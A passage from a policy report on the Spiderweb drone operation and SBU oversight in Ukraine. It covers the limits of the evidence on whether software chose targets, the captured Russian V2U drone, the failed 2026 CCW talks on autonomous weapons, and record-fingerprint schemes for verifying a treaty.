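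The same think tank argues in *The Security Service of Ukraine Between War and Law* that the service's powers are too broad, a legacy of the Soviet habit of making one body responsible for almost everything. Parliament expanded those powers six weeks after Spiderweb. According to the service's *NATO-Ukraine Interoperability Roadmap*, a law of 16 July 2025 allowed Centre "A" to grow to 10,000 people and clarified the service's right to use military weapons under the armed forces' rules.

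Parliament also has less say over the service's leadership than the constitution suggests. It votes on a permanent head, but the president can name an acting head without a vote. Radio Svoboda reported that in July 2026 Zelensky replaced one acting head, Yevhenii Khmara, who had also led Centre "A", with another, Oleksandr Poklad.

A scandal has led Ukraine's parliament to consider reforming the SBU, the country's security service. In November 2026 Poklad told a closed meeting of parliament's security committee that officers implicated in a case known as Carthage had been suspended, and he promised to support deep reform, according to the Ukrainian news report *Реформа СБУ*. The committee has begun drafting a bill to make the service more accountable and remove its powers over business. Ukrinform wrote that the affair had revived the question of how closed the service should be. A committee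 with the right clearances could now examine Spiderweb without endangering the operation, including how many drones switched to software control and what they would have done if a bomber had moved.

### Why the usual evidence cannot settle the question

Investigators of drone strikes mostly work with five kinds of evidence. Each can help answer some questions, but the choice of target usually leaves no physical trace.

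| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | The model, its parts and sometimes its supplier | Which mode was on |
| Satellite images | What burned, and roughly when | How anyone controlled the drones |
| Video | The final approach, and signs of manual steering | Who chose the target before the clip began |
| Makers' brochures | What the company wants buyers to believe the drone can do | Which version the buyer received and how the unit set it up |
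| Officials' statements | How the attackers say they chose targets | Whether they are telling the truth |

Combining several kinds of evidence helps answer some questions. Satellite images and video exposed the gap between 41 aircraft hit and about 12 destroyed, because burnt bombers leave physical evidence that outsiders can check. Satellite images could not have shown whether Ukraine's security service was lying about its operators.

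Video of a drone's flight is weak evidence of whether a person or software chose the target. Clumsy steering suggests that a person was flying at that moment, but software may have proposed the target a minute earlier. Smooth steering also proves little, since a skilled pilot can fly smoothly and software can steer towards an aircraft that a person has picked.

Of the five kinds of evidence, only statements directly address who chose the target, so people give them more weight than they deserve. Statements are most useful when they contain details that someone could later check. Maliuk's claim that each operator had a specific aircraft is more useful than a general assurance of human control because a record of the assignments could confirm or contradict it, though the service has not published one.

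### What the V2U's hardware added

Captured drones can provide more evidence. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, published details of the V2U, a one-way attack drone that Russian forces were using near the city of Sumy. HUR found a camera and a small computer with an American Nvidia module, powerful enough to recognise objects while the drone was flying. The drone had only one satellite navigation receiver, so HUR thought it probably also navigated by comparing the view below with stored images. HUR concluded that the V2U could search for and select targets on its own.

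The V2U's hardware makes that conclusion plausible. A drone needs a camera or other sensor and a computer to pick a lorry out of traffic, so the lack of a computer would have ruled out target recognition. But the presence of one shows only that recognition is possible. The V2U also carried a mobile network modem, which could let an operator watch the video and approve a target, so the same parts would suit either a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon.

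Recovered software would be much better evidence. Investigators could learn from its recognition program which targets the drone was trained to find, such as tanks and lorries, and its settings might show whether it had to wait for approval. A log might record that no command arrived before the final dive. These files can survive if the warhead fails to explode, although the maker may have encrypted them or set them to erase themselves. Settings may also differ between drones, so those on one failed drone may not apply to others.

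HUR is also a party to the war and has an interest in showing that Western and Chinese parts end up in Russian weapons. Other engineers can check a list of components against photographs, but they would need to see the code to check a claim about how the drone selects targets. If anyone had published a similar examination of a Kargu-2 from Libya, it might at least have tested STM's statement about the button.

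### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. Their latest review conference took place in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. Before it, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that the delegates would discuss what could become the basis of a future instrument on autonomous weapons.

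Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

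By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. According to Løvold, American and Russian objections had weakened it. States that wanted a treaty kept making concessions, such as accepting an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements instead of a "protocol". At about two on Saturday morning, they were still trying to keep the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia refused both. The final text commits states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain unsettled.

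Løvold favours a treaty, but others describe the result similarly. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, notes that delegates could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to the United States and Russia. The talks can still produce a binding protocol, but either country can block it.

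States that want binding rules could negotiate them elsewhere without needing Russian or American consent, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But a new treaty would bind only the states that joined, and neither Russia nor the United States joined the earlier two. The new treaty could still restrict what its members buy, sell and allow on their territory.

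### Whether anyone could check a treaty

None of the wordings that Løvold records mentions secret units or includes inspections or any other form of verification, and the CCW has no inspectors of its own. A treaty would legally bind the whole state, including its security services and special forces. But a government that refuses to discuss its special forces with its own parliament is unlikely to report on their drones to a conference in Geneva.

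Inspectors would also struggle to know what to look for. They can measure a missile or take a sample from a chemical plant, but a drone's compliance may depend on a software setting that an operator could change after the inspectors left.

In Libya, the UN was able to conclude that Turkey had broken the arms embargo even though Turkey resisted inspection. On 10 June 2020 an EU naval mission tried three times to inspect the cargo ship Cirkin, which it had orders to check under the embargo. Turkish frigates escorting the ship said it was under their protection, and it unloaded secretly at Misrata the next day. The Panel found Turkey's claim that the cargo was medical supplies "totally unconvincing" and concluded that the voyage had broken the embargo. It also held Turkey responsible for delivering the Kargu-2, and did not need to establish how anyone had used it. A ban on deliveries is easier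 to monitor than a ban on a software mode, because deliveries leave physical evidence, such as ships, crates and wrecks, that the sender does not control.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed making states preserve the missing evidence by keeping a record of each engagement, including the sensor data and the operator's commands. The state would send an international body only a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if anyone alters them. If another country later complained about a strike, the state could produce the record and the body could check it against the code.

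Under such a system, Ukraine's security service could have filed fingerprints of its operators' target assignments on the day of the attack without revealing its agents or methods. Years later, the records could show that a person had chosen each bomber as a target. They would be less informative about the drones that lost their signal, because the only record of what the software did next may have been destroyed with the aircraft. A fingerprint also cannot show that the original record was truthful, and a state could refuse to produce the file. But the refusal would be public, and other governments could draw their own conclusions from it.
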